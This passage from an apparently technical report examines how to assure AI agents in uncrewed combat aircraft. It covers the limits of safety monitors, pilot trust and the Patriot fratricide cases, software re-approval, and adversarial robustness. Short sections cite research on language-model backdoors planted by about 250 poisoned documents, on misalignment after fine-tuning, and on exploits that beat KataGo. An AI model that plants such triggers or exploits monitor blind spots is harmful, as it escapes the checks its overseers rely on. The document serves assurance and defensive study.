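### What a monitor cannot catch

A monitor can enforce only limits that engineers can express in terms of things the aircraft measures. Limits on height, speed and distance are easy to express this way. A rule against attacking friendly aircraft is much harder, because the monitor would have to identify which aircraft are friendly. An agent could fire at a friendly jet 20 miles away without breaking any limit on how it flies.

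A monitor with simple rules can reduce this risk. It could block weapons release outside an approved area or without a pilot's consent. But inside the area, a pilot who trusts a wrong label may still consent to an attack on the wrong target. Engineers could add a second network to check the first one's labels, which would help if the two made different mistakes, but they could not prove this monitor correct either.

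The monitor also lets poor tactics through, because an agent can obey every limit and still waste its missiles, abandon its leader or fly to where the enemy can easily shoot it down. Engineers can set limits that prevent some bad decisions, for instance by requiring enough fuel to get home. They cannot do this for tactics in general, because a monitor that could judge tactics would be as complicated as the agent.

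Limits can also conflict. The Guardrails backup turn keeps the jet away from a fence, but the published version does not account for other aircraft, so it could steer the jet into a wingman. If the makers add a separate collision monitor, the two may command opposite turns. Nagarajan and colleagues say that designers must set clear priorities among multiple monitors and that the problem needs more research. The makers should test situations in which no command satisfies every limit, and decide beforehand which limit the aircraft will break.

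### The price of intervening

Every monitor sometimes misses a danger and sometimes intervenes when there is none. Widening its buffer reduces missed dangers but causes more unnecessary interventions. The right balance depends on the consequences of each mistake. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors, where needless reopening is acceptable because passengers can take the stairs, with Auto GCAS, where one pilot thought that a single false pull-up would make pilots switch the system off.

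For a combat agent, the balance may change between training and war. Suppose an agent gives 100 dangerous commands in 10,000 intercepts, and every one that the monitor misses destroys the aircraft. Suppose also that in combat, one unnecessary intervention in 25 lets an enemy shoot the aircraft down. With invented figures for two buffers, the losses would be:

| Per 10,000 intercepts | Wide buffer | Narrow buffer |
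|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands missed | 1 | 5 |
| Unnecessary interventions | 400 | 50 |
| Aircraft lost in training | 1 | 5 |
| Aircraft lost in combat | 17 | 7 |

If all losses count equally, as they do in the table, the wide buffer is better in training and the narrow one in combat. But a commander might weigh some losses more heavily than others. Suppose that each missed command destroyed a crewed jet instead of the agent's own aircraft, while the enemy shot down only drones. The force would then lose one crewed jet and 16 drones with the wide buffer, or five crewed jets and two drones with the narrow one, so a commander might reasonably choose the wide buffer even in combat.

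Auto GCAS already offers such a choice. Its normal setting has buffers suitable for most flying, and its minimum setting allows very low flight with less protection. An uncrewed fighter could have similar settings, but the makers would need evidence for each one, and the approval should specify who may select each setting and where.

The makers should also measure the agent's performance with the monitor switched on. An agent that succeeds on 97% of intercepts by itself would fall to about 93%, below the 95% requirement, if the monitor needlessly broke off 4% of them. Guardrails describes a milder form of this problem. The safety system began to act well before the jet reached the floor, which made some safe airspace harder to use. Singletary and colleagues could reduce the bouncing near the limits by giving the backup more control, but the pilot would then have less.

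## Preparing pilots and commanders to rely on it correctly

A monitor with simple rules cannot detect a bad tactic or a misidentified target, so air forces usually leave those errors for a person to catch. Whether people catch them depends on when and how much they rely on the system.

Trust is the pilot's expectation that the system will do its job. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which engineers establish from test data, simulation and flight. Reliance is what the pilot does, such as leaving an agent in control or accepting its label. A pilot over-relies by leaving the agent in control when it is about to fail, and under-relies by taking over when it would have succeeded.

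The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory had 17 active-duty military aviators complete four trials of a simulator task in which they did several flying jobs at once with help from automation. Their stated trust in the automation did not predict how much they used it. A study this small could easily miss a weak relationship, but the laboratory reasonably concluded that questionnaires alone are not enough.

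Official statements tend to focus on raising trust, but more trust is an improvement only if the system warrants it. In the Air & Space Forces Association's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey set out a five-year vision of "high trust human machine teams". *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, recommended simulations and exercises to boost operators' trust in uncrewed jets.

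### Measuring reliance

Evaluators can measure how much pilots rely on an agent by planting faults in it and counting how often the pilots take over. In a hypothetical trial, two pilots each supervise 200 simulated runs, and the agent is faulty in 20 of them.

| | Cautious pilot | Trusting pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in the 20 faulty runs | 18 | 8 |
| Takeovers in the 180 sound runs | 54 | 4 |
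| Share of takeovers that were justified | 25% | 67% |
| Faults missed (over-reliance) | 10% | 60% |
| Needless takeovers in sound runs (under-reliance) | 30% | 2% |

The trusting pilot looks better when measured by the share of takeovers that were justified, even though that pilot missed 12 of the 20 faults. A reviewer therefore needs both the rate of missed faults and the rate of unnecessary takeovers.

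When a pilot takes over from the agent in a real flight, nobody knows what the agent would have done otherwise. Kendall suggested using intensive simulation to judge whether operators' interventions were necessary, according to Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026). Engineers could restart the encounter in the simulator from the moment of takeover and let the agent continue, but this works only if the simulator includes whatever worried the pilot.

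Pilots' predictions can reveal misplaced trust before it causes them to miss a needed takeover. Evaluators can pause a run and ask pilots what the agent will do next, or how likely it is to succeed. Pilots who expect 90% of intercepts to succeed when only 70% do are overconfident in the agent, even if they have not yet missed a fault.

Workload matters because a pilot who can catch every fault when that is the only task may miss many while flying a fighter. Hartzler and Scielzo asked participants to report their trust during a task and found significantly worse results under heavier workloads.

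### What studies of pilots have found

Researchers have studied trust in Auto GCAS, a system that fighter pilots use every day. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) linked test pilots' trust to infrequent nuisance activations, a recovery manoeuvre like a pilot's own, and training. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots about how they formed their opinions of the system, including the influence of stories and its reputation. In a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, those who found the system more useful reported using it more.

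These findings help designers build a system that pilots will leave switched on. Interviews and surveys are worse at detecting over-reliance. Pilots might, for example, fly lower because they expect the system to rescue them. An air force could check for this by comparing recorded pull-up heights from before and after it introduced the system.

Researchers in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used live flights to study whether pilots trusted the AI and whether they took over when appropriate, according to the Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*. In one experiment on trust in dogfighting, nine pilots flew nine live-flight scenarios, managing a mission while an agent controlled their own aircraft. The researchers recorded eye movements, mental workload and performance on the mission task. A pilot who keeps checking the agent's flying probably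 doesn't trust it, but one who never checks may be trusting, overloaded or inattentive, so eye movements need to be interpreted alongside the other measures.

Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes how the contractor SoarTech modelled pilots' trust using physiological data and their interactions with the system. SoarTech recorded the AI's trustworthiness separately, and planned to compare the two and bring the pilots' trust into line with what the AI could do. This comparison is the right one because neither measurement alone can reveal over-reliance.

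Smith and Schnell, in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system for managing pilots' attention while their aircraft carried out combat manoeuvres. Pilots using it performed better on their other tasks, had a lower workload and trusted the autonomy more. The first two results are clear gains, but the increase in trust is a gain only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before.

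A pilot who directs several aircraft may need to trust each one differently. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a US Air Force simulation that looked for a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable drone lowers a pilot's trust in the reliable ones. Giving the drones different names and apparent capabilities did not significantly change how experienced fighter pilots judged them. Labels on a display will therefore probably not solve the problem, and pilots may need to see each drone's own record. They also need to know whether each drone will continue its task, because some operators on the Norwegian drone course did not know this.

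### The Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed its crew of two. The battery's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the official British inquiry, found that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the battery's operators had waited. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

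Another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during the same campaign, killing its pilot. In the US Army study *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against enemy missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, so the two shootdowns amount to roughly one in 20,000, a rate that would look excellent in a test report. But because there were so few enemy missiles, nearly one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often an alarm is right, which depends on how many friends and enemies are in the sky as well as on the classifier. The board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this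 war.

The Patriot crew's trust was only one cause. The British inquiry also blamed overly broad classification criteria, missing communications equipment and a fault in the Tornado's identification transponder that the Tornado's crew did not know about. US investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Hawley traces the problem to decisions made years earlier, after tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested that assumption.

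Accounts differ on how long the crew had to make the Tornado decision. The British inquiry gives about a minute, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. They may have measured from different events. A minute might be enough to query another unit, but ten seconds is barely enough to read the display. Anyone who claims that operators have time to intervene should state when that time starts and ends.

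### Whether a human in control is a safeguard

Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement over the use of force, but a person can't exercise much judgement with too little time or information. Suppose an uncrewed wingman turns towards its leader from 3,000 feet away and closes at 300 feet per second. They will collide in ten seconds. If the leader's pilot needs two seconds to understand and act, the command takes one second to arrive and the wingman needs four to get clear, the pilot must notice the danger within three seconds. A pilot who glances at the wingman's display every 20 seconds will notice in time only about 15% of the time. An alarm would help, but a computer that can detect the danger early enough to sound one could usually turn the wingman away itself.

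AI systems can generate plans faster than commanders can review them. In US Air Force experiments in 2025, two AI systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems within an hour, according to ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI*. Reading each one for ten seconds would take almost 17 hours. A commander who picks from the top of such a list relies on the ranking method, so that method needs its own evidence of reliability.

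The display also has to give the operator enough information to question the system's label. A pilot who sees only "hostile, 95%" can accept or reject it but cannot check it. The sensor image, the target's transponder reply and a track from another aircraft would each provide some independent evidence. The Patriot crew could see little of the wider air picture because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

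Jamming can prevent anyone from controlling the aircraft. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that some drones in Ukraine use computer vision to continue towards their targets when their communications fail, according to MeriTalk's *Caine Urges Joint Force to Adapt Now for Contested, Technology-Driven War*. This makes them more useful in combat, but nobody can then call them off. If a maker counts a human veto as a safeguard, the aircraft must do something safe when it cannot receive that veto. Blocking weapons release whenever the link is down would protect friendly forces, but an enemy could then disarm the aircraft by jamming it.

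An operator may be too busy to use the link even when it works. Search (2026), the first Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, wrote in *A Rulebook for Surprises* that a fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might manage one instruction to a drone every five minutes. One person could fly one drone when landing it with a joystick, Search wrote, but potentially hundreds when they patrol fixed areas. The number of aircraft per operator therefore means little unless the maker also states the task.

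The hardest judgement is whether a strange action is a mistake or a good idea. In an early flight, the agent had only to hold a height and speed inside a defined area. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered it onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. Overriding it did almost no harm in that case, but interrupting an evasive manoeuvre, even one as odd as the push to the left in Have Remy, could lead to the loss of the aircraft.

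According to Search, no current guidance teaches operators to tell whether an agent's unexpected action is clever or a malfunction. Search proposes a manual that grades tasks by how difficult they are for the agent, and maps, made with simulators, of the conditions in which the agent is reliable. A pilot could then ask whether the agent is usually reliable in the current conditions, which is much easier than judging an unfamiliar manoeuvre in two seconds. But any errors in the simulators would carry over to the maps, and an enemy could create conditions that the maps do not cover.

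Cropsey has suggested restricting AI, at least at first, to narrow uses where people have a good sense of what the answer should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. This makes errors easier to spot but gives up some of the inventive behaviour that makes agents attractive.

### When caution costs lives

These questions came up repeatedly at the Air & Space Forces Association's conference in September 2026. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the counter-drone company Epirus, considers trust crucial when crews have only seconds to respond. Hiatt expects people to start inside the decision loop and eventually move outside it. Other panellists warned of fast, reckless enemy AI with less oversight. Caine told the conference that the side that decides and acts first would have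 the advantage. The same day, critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Hiatt's company sells counter-drone weapons, but the argument does not depend on that. If a crew hesitates while drones are seconds away, people may die. Kendall had gone further in July, saying that once AI is better than people at deciding whom to kill, and people are confident that it is, they should "let the AI do it".

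The two pilots in the hypothetical trial show when caution does harm. Suppose they supervise 1,000 missile evasions, the agent gets one in 100 wrong, and every wrong evasion destroys the aircraft unless the pilot takes over. Suppose also that one in 20 needless takeovers lets the missile hit.

| Aircraft lost per 1,000 evasions | No takeovers | Cautious pilot | Trusting pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrong once in 100 | 10 | 16 | 7 |
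| Agent wrong once in 10 | 100 | 24 | 61 |

A cautious pilot supervising the better agent loses more aircraft than that agent would lose unsupervised, but the same caution saves most of the aircraft when the pilot supervises the worse agent. The right amount of trust therefore depends on the agent's measured error rate, and airmen cannot work it out from general advice to trust AI more or less. Evaluators can also test Kendall's condition by giving the same cases to the AI alone, to people alone and to people supervising the AI, and comparing the results.

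Tucker (2026) reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. Permissions matter because a pilot who expects to be punished for an agent's mistake, but not for taking over needlessly, has good reason to rely on the agent too little.

### What an assessor should ask to see

Methods for testing this are still developing. In 2023 the Pentagon set up a centre for measuring "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches what a system can do. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Army laboratory's task of developing test standards for AI-enabled weapons as part of that work. Meanwhile, assessors should ask the air force to set its own pass marks before trials begin.

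Training records should show what operators can do, not just that they attended. Hawley watched a Patriot unit prepare for a test of new software in 2005 and 2006. The unit completed its training events without meeting its performance objectives, and crews shot down friendly aircraft again in the test. For an agent, the records should include each operator's predictions of the agent's behaviour and the operator's results in the conditions where the agent is weakest.

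The trials should include unannounced errors, such as a false position report or a wrong label given with high confidence. They should also include strange but sound manoeuvres, so that an operator can't pass by overriding everything unusual. Some trials should run for hours with one fault or none, because operators who meet a fault in every tenth run will probably stay more alert than they would after months of uneventful flying. Operators should have their normal workload, and the link should be jammed in some runs.

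Takeover results should list missed faults, late takeovers and needless takeovers separately, for each type of fault and level of workload. The arithmetic for flight tests also applies to people, so operators who catch all 30 planted faults in time could still be missing almost 10% of such faults. Those faults should be spread across many operators, because one exceptional pilot's record is weak evidence of how the rest of the squadron would perform.

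## Keeping approval valid when software, missions and opponents change

Airworthiness officials approve a configuration, meaning a particular aircraft with listed software versions and settings, for stated uses. But military users want to change the software as soon as an enemy changes tactics. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Eyes Faster Software Updates for More Aircraft*, a senior US general said that older aircraft sometimes go 18 months between updates. One reason to hurry, according to an analyst in the same article, is that both sides jam satellite navigation around the Persian Gulf, so aircraft need new software to cope with missing or false signals. The U.S. Air Force aims to swap mission software between aircraft "in hours rather than months", according to *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the official page for its interface standard.

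Loading the software took minutes in a demonstration on an F-22. Deciding whether the old approval still holds takes longer, and the evidence needed depends on the kind of change.

| Change | When the new behaviour first appears | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain an agent on the ground | Before release, so testers can examine it | Tests of the new version and a comparison with the old one |
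| The aircraft switches between approved agents in flight | Before the flight for each agent, but perhaps not for the handover | Approval of each agent on that aircraft, and tests of the handover |
| The software adjusts itself in flight | Only during the flight | Proof or tests that the adjustment stays within limits, whatever the software learns |

### Swapping mission software in the air

Northrop Grumman demonstrated two ways of switching software in 2026 on Talon IQ, a test system built around a crewed jet called the Model 437. In March, full control passed from Northrop's mission software, Prism, to Shield AI's Hivemind. Hivemind flew patrol patterns and simulated attacks, then control returned to Prism. On 15 April, Prism kept control of the mission but used a single skill, flying a combat air patrol, supplied by Applied Intuition and Accelint.

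An uncrewed aircraft had already done something similar on 24 February, when Anduril's YFQ-44A switched from Hivemind to Anduril's own Lattice without landing, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reported. Lattice then repeated Hivemind's test points, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). Repeating the same tests in one flight is a good way to compare two programs because the aircraft and most of the conditions stay the same, but neither company published a comparison.

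The flights show that planned swaps can work, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly an air force could approve new software. Hivemind flew on Talon IQ after a single day of hardware-in-the-loop testing, according to Shield AI (2026). *Northrop Grumman’s Talon IQ testbed hot-swaps AI brains mid-flight* (Breaking Defense, 2026) explains that ground tests can be this short because a pilot is on board as a back-up, and that an entirely uncrewed aircraft would need much longer testing. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (Taylor, 2025) reports that a swap that once took four months now takes less than five hours, but this was done in a laboratory and replaced the interface that people use to control the aircraft, not the agent.

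Accounts of the April flight differ on the order of the swaps. McDonald (2026), in *Northrop Grumman completes eighth mission autonomy test flight, proving mid-flight software swap*, puts Accelint's software before Applied Intuition's, while Northrop Grumman's press release, reprinted in EDR Magazine's *Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ swaps autonomy skills in flight* (2026), gives the reverse order. The order hardly matters for a demonstration, but after a crash investigators would need to know which program gave each command, so the aircraft should log every handover.

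### What the interface has to guarantee

These swaps rely on keeping flight autonomy separate from the mission autonomy that sends it commands. The US government-owned Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) standardises the messages between them, so companies can replace the mission software without redesigning the flight software (*CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

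The Air Force's architectures allow rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness", according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*. But in the Air Force slides *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board*, Liu and Noble (2026) promise only "reduced" airworthiness impacts for A-GRA. They promise no impact only for a companion architecture that covers equipment such as sensors. The more modest claim is easier to defend, because mission autonomy steers the aircraft and a sensor update normally does not.

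For the separation to protect the aircraft, the flight software has to behave safely whatever the mission software does. Testers can check this without a real agent:

| The flight software must | Testers can |
|---|---|
| Block or soften any command that would break a flight limit | Connect a program that searches for the most dangerous commands |
| Keep running if the mission software fails | Crash the mission program, fill its memory and flood the connection with messages |
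| Obey only one mission program at a time | Order swaps during hard turns, and interrupt some halfway |
| Interpret each command as the sender intended | Compare the aircraft's response with the intended one, including its units |
| Reach a safe state when commands stop | Cut the connection in each phase of flight and time the response |

If the flight software passes testing with a deliberately hostile program, the results should also apply to later agents. The Air Current reports that the X-62A's safety trips similarly stayed the same when engineers added learned models.

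The published accounts suggest that the separation is not complete. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force unit that experiments with these aircraft, said the unit was checking whether the AI pilots could stay in their assigned space and avoid other aircraft. Northrop says its mission software keeps the aircraft clear of other vehicles in real time. If collision avoidance depends on the mission software, an update to that software can cause a collision even if every message meets the standard. The makers must either put collision avoidance on the flight side or test it again after each update.

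Meeting the standard also takes work. Liu and Noble list test scores for five companies' versions of one communications function under the companion architecture. Four companies passed between 9 and 13 of the 14 tests. The fifth claimed to have passed all 14, but an outside laboratory was still checking. Such scores are normal for unfinished software, so a buyer should ask for test results rather than rely on a claim of compliance. Even a perfect score would show only that the software exchanges messages correctly.

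An agent may also need new evidence for each type of aircraft. If it learned to fly a jet that turns at 15 degrees per second, it may start a turn too late in one that turns at only 10. The U.S. Air Force can license mission software from any of six companies for its two types of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which makes 12 combinations. If every company released an update each month for both types, officials would have to make 144 approval decisions a year.

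### Why a small retraining can affect everything

When a programmer changes one rule in hand-written software, engineers can usually trace which functions use it. They can't isolate a change to a neural network in this way, because the same weights contribute to its answers in many situations. In the two-neuron wingman network described earlier, changing one number from 2.5 to 1.9 raised the output by 0.6 for every input. Engineers might make that change to help the wingman catch up sooner from a mile away, but it would also make the wingman speed up when it is only 400 feet behind its leader and already closing.

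Retraining a large network on one task can also change its behavior on unrelated tasks, as an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) showed. They retrained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. On a selection of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. A combat agent is a very different kind of network, so the 20% figure does not carry over to it.

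An update can raise a model's average score while introducing new errors. Suppose an old model identifies 950 of 1,000 radar signals correctly and its replacement identifies 960. The new model may have corrected 40 errors and introduced 30 others, in cases where pilots had learned to trust the old one. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) found that people working with an AI adviser could perform worse after an update made it more accurate, because its new errors did not match what they had learned to expect.

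### A procedure for re-approval

Suppose an intercept agent often loses its target in cloud, so engineers retrain it. They and the approving authority could then take these steps:

1. Record the change, including the new weights, the training data, the simulator version and the reason. Give the finished file a digital fingerprint, so that the aircraft can refuse to load any other.
2. List the claims that supported the old approval and mark those that the change may affect. For a retrained network, that means almost every claim about its behaviour. Claims about the flight software can stand if neither it nor the interface has changed.
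3. Repeat a fixed set of tests to find lost abilities, then run fresh tests that the developers have not seen.
4. Run the old and new versions through identical encounters and examine the differences.
5. Release the new version to a few aircraft first.
6. Monitor its performance, and whether conditions still match the operating domain.
7. Keep the previous version ready, with a rule for when to go back to it.

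If the comparison in step 4 runs both versions through the same 10,000 simulated intercepts, reviewers can start with every case in which the old version succeeded and the new one failed. They should also look at successful intercepts in which the two flew very different paths, because the new version may have found a risky shortcut. The largest differences make good test points for real flights, and with in-flight swapping a crew could fly the same test point with both versions a few minutes apart.

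Releasing in stages limits the damage from a fault that testing missed. Suppose 150 aircraft each fly six hours a week, and a new version destroys an aircraft once in 300 hours on average. If all of them received it at once, the air force could expect to lose three in the first week. If only five received it, the expected loss would be 0.1 aircraft. Those five would have about a 33% chance of revealing the fault within four weeks, so a month without a loss is weak evidence that the update is safe. The U.S. Air Force's page on A-GRA lists sending updates to the entire uncrewed fleet "simultaneously" as an advantage. A simultaneous release may be worth the risk in an emergency, but it should not be the normal method.

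Monitoring can show that conditions have changed even when the software has not. Suppose that the infrared sensor lost its target in 5% of the intercepts used to support the approval, but in 8 of the latest 40. If nothing had changed, eight or more losses would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 batches of 40 intercepts. The cause might be a new enemy decoy, worn sensors or a cloudy month. The loss rate alone can't distinguish between these, but the squadron should restrict the agent to conditions where it still works until someone finds the cause.

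Going back to an old version can also be unsafe. The old agent may have the weakness that prompted the update. It may also not work with the aircraft's newer maps or message formats, so testers need to try the combination in advance. Pilots also need to know which version they are flying with.

### How fast re-approval can be

When software must be updated within hours, there is time for simulated tests but not for 59 new intercepts, so approval has to rely mainly on existing evidence. One approach is to agree beforehand which kinds of change are allowed and which tests each must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this for some medical software that uses AI. An air force might, for example, allow overnight additions to a list of known radars but require new test flights whenever engineers retrain an agent that steers the aircraft.

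Some officials want to go further and approve the process that builds and tests software instead of each new version. At a conference described in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *LCID 2026* (2026), Colonel Paul Tinker called for "certifying the pipeline, not the product". This makes sense only if the process reliably rejects bad versions, which reviewers could test by secretly submitting 59 faulty updates. If it rejected them all, it would probably miss fewer than 5% of similar faults, by the same calculation as for the 59 intercepts. It could still miss a fault that its simulator cannot reproduce.

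At the same event, Lily Arcusa, the official responsible for the technical airworthiness of Air Force weapon systems, described moving some lower-risk work to the offices that manage each programme. Arcusa said the wider reform was not about cutting corners. A programme office under pressure to deliver still has a reason to call an update low-risk, so someone outside the office should check a sample of those decisions.

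### Software that adjusts itself in flight

Many aircraft already adapt in a limited way. Engineers store control settings for different speeds and heights, and the flight computer picks the right ones. Because the settings are fixed, engineers can test each one beforehand, as Jacklin (2008) explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*. A learning controller instead works out new settings in flight. It might save an aircraft with a damaged wing, but Jacklin warns that a malfunction could make a healthy aircraft impossible to fly.

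An X-15 research aircraft crashed in 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. In *Adaptive flight control testing benefits TPS, university students*, Ball quotes a NASA report attributing the crash to an adaptive controller that could not cope with adverse conditions.

In 2024 Lockheed Martin and the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew an adaptive system called SAFE on the X-62A. It corrects the jet's flight controls in flight, so the jet does not have to land for engineers to adjust them. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes a "learn-on-the-fly" capability but says that the next version will use online learning to correct control errors, so it is unclear how much the tested version learned. Lockheed did not publish the number of test points, a list of simulated faults or any measure of improvement. Each aircraft type would need its own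 evidence, although Lockheed says that SAFE can be added to any aircraft.

Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, gave a much fuller account of a learning controller on a Cessna Citation business jet. The controller started with no knowledge of the aircraft. It moved the control surfaces for about 20 seconds, estimated how the jet responded, and in most later trials kept updating that estimate as it flew. It failed in 7 of 36 trials:

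| Campaign | Trials | Failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | In two, the controller's learned model was inverted; the others involved oscillation or drifting out of level flight |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 | The learning period was too short |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 | The crew moved the flaps to 40 degrees and back while the controller was learning |

The improvement is real, but both attempts at that last flap sequence failed. The controller had coped when the crew set the flaps to 40 degrees before switching it on, so the difficulty was in adapting to the change. Konatala and colleagues also left four of their 15 specifications unverified, including those for turbulence and engine failure, even though coping with unexpected faults is the main reason for building such a controller.

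Nobody can test settings that do not exist yet, so the evidence has to cover the learning process. Konatala and colleagues used a program to search for the combinations of weight, balance and aerodynamic errors that made their controller perform worst. The makers can also limit how far and how fast the settings may move, and provide a fixed controller to take over. Long, calm flights need testing as well as violent ones. Jacklin explains that the controls hardly move in steady flight, which gives the software little to learn from, and it may start fitting its model to sensor noise.

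A combat agent that learned new tactics in flight would be even harder to approve. After a week, 150 aircraft could be running 150 different agents. It is much safer to record data in the air, retrain on the ground and send every aircraft a version that testers have examined.

### When the opponent chooses the inputs

A high average score gives little protection against an enemy who finds a weakness, such as the intercept agent's failures near the sun. Suppose an agent wins 99% of encounters, and the other 1% share a condition in which it always loses. If an enemy discovers that condition and can recreate it half the time, the agent's success rate falls to about 50%, although its software has not changed.

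Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. They trained an opponent to exploit it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it played so badly that amateurs could beat it. Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) then tested several defences, including retraining KataGo on such defeats. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained opponents overcame every defence. KataGo learned by playing against itself, as Helsing's Centaur does. A strong record against ordinary opponents therefore cannot rule out a similar weakness in Centaur, but air combat differs from Go in many ways, so these results do not show that it has one.

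DARPA started its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) because defences against one known attack often failed against others. Its researchers released testing tools and more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns meant to fool object detectors. Many patterns lost their effect under real lighting and viewing angles, but some still caused false detections, occasionally in detectors they had not been designed to fool. Software could also flag many patterns as suspicious. Laboratory results can therefore overstate a threat, but this does not justify trusting a defence that only its inventors have tested. Outside GARD, Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences whose inventors had already tried to break them.

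In 2025 DARPA started another programme, SABER, to build a team that attacks military AI systems under operational conditions. The useful result for an approval is the worst failure the team found, along with how long it searched and how much it knew about the system. Finding no failure in two days without access to the agent is weak evidence, much weaker than finding none in two months with full access. The result also applies only to the version the team attacked.

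Testers need to test the whole aircraft against jamming and false navigation signals, because the network may respond correctly to a wrong position. One common safeguard compares the satellite position with one from an inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's own movements. A typical inertial system drifts by about one nautical mile an hour, so after 15 minutes the comparison cannot reliably detect a false shift of less than about 460 metres. Tests should include false positions that shift gradually as well as suddenly, and the buffer around any geofence should cover errors that the comparison cannot detect.

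Every retraining also gives an enemy another chance to corrupt the data. Even a small share of bad data can do harm. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 corrupted documents could plant a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. For a combat aircraft, the danger is greatest in recordings from missions near the enemy, because the enemy decides what the sensors see there. An enemy could behave one way for months, wait for the air force to retrain on that behavior, and then change it.

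Besides recording where each batch of data came from, engineers can keep new data separate until someone has checked it. They can also train the agent with and without a suspicious batch and compare the results. A large difference is a reason to investigate, but the batch may be harmful even if the difference is small, because a hidden trigger may have no effect until the enemy uses it.

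## Assembling the assurance case and judging it

When an agent is ready for approval, its makers may have hazard tables, training records, proofs, flight logs and operator trial results. Someone then has to decide whether this evidence shows that the aircraft is fit to use. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can challenge it.

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the aircraft stays above 10,000 feet". The evidence is whatever people measured, proved or observed, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. A good case also states doubts, which are reasons the claim might be false despite the evidence, such as an enemy deceiving the height sensor. Engineers divide a broad claim into narrower ones until they can test or prove each directly, and often draw the result as a tree.

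The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* warns that teams often collect evidence without explaining how it relates to their claims. It also calls for a precise context, because a team cannot argue that a jet is safe without stating where and how it will fly.

### A method for learned components

The best-known method for machine learning comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

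1. Establish which of the system's hazards the learned component could contribute to.
2. Turn the component's safety requirements into ones that engineers can test on a model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Verify the finished model.
6. Install it in the system and test it there.

For each stage, the method provides an outline argument that makers fill in with their own claims and evidence. In one example, a car must locate pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. This becomes a requirement that the boxes the model draws around pedestrians be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would fit. Someone still has to argue that boxes this accurate let the car stop in time. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a car's emergency brake, reports that it produced 34 separate items of evidence.

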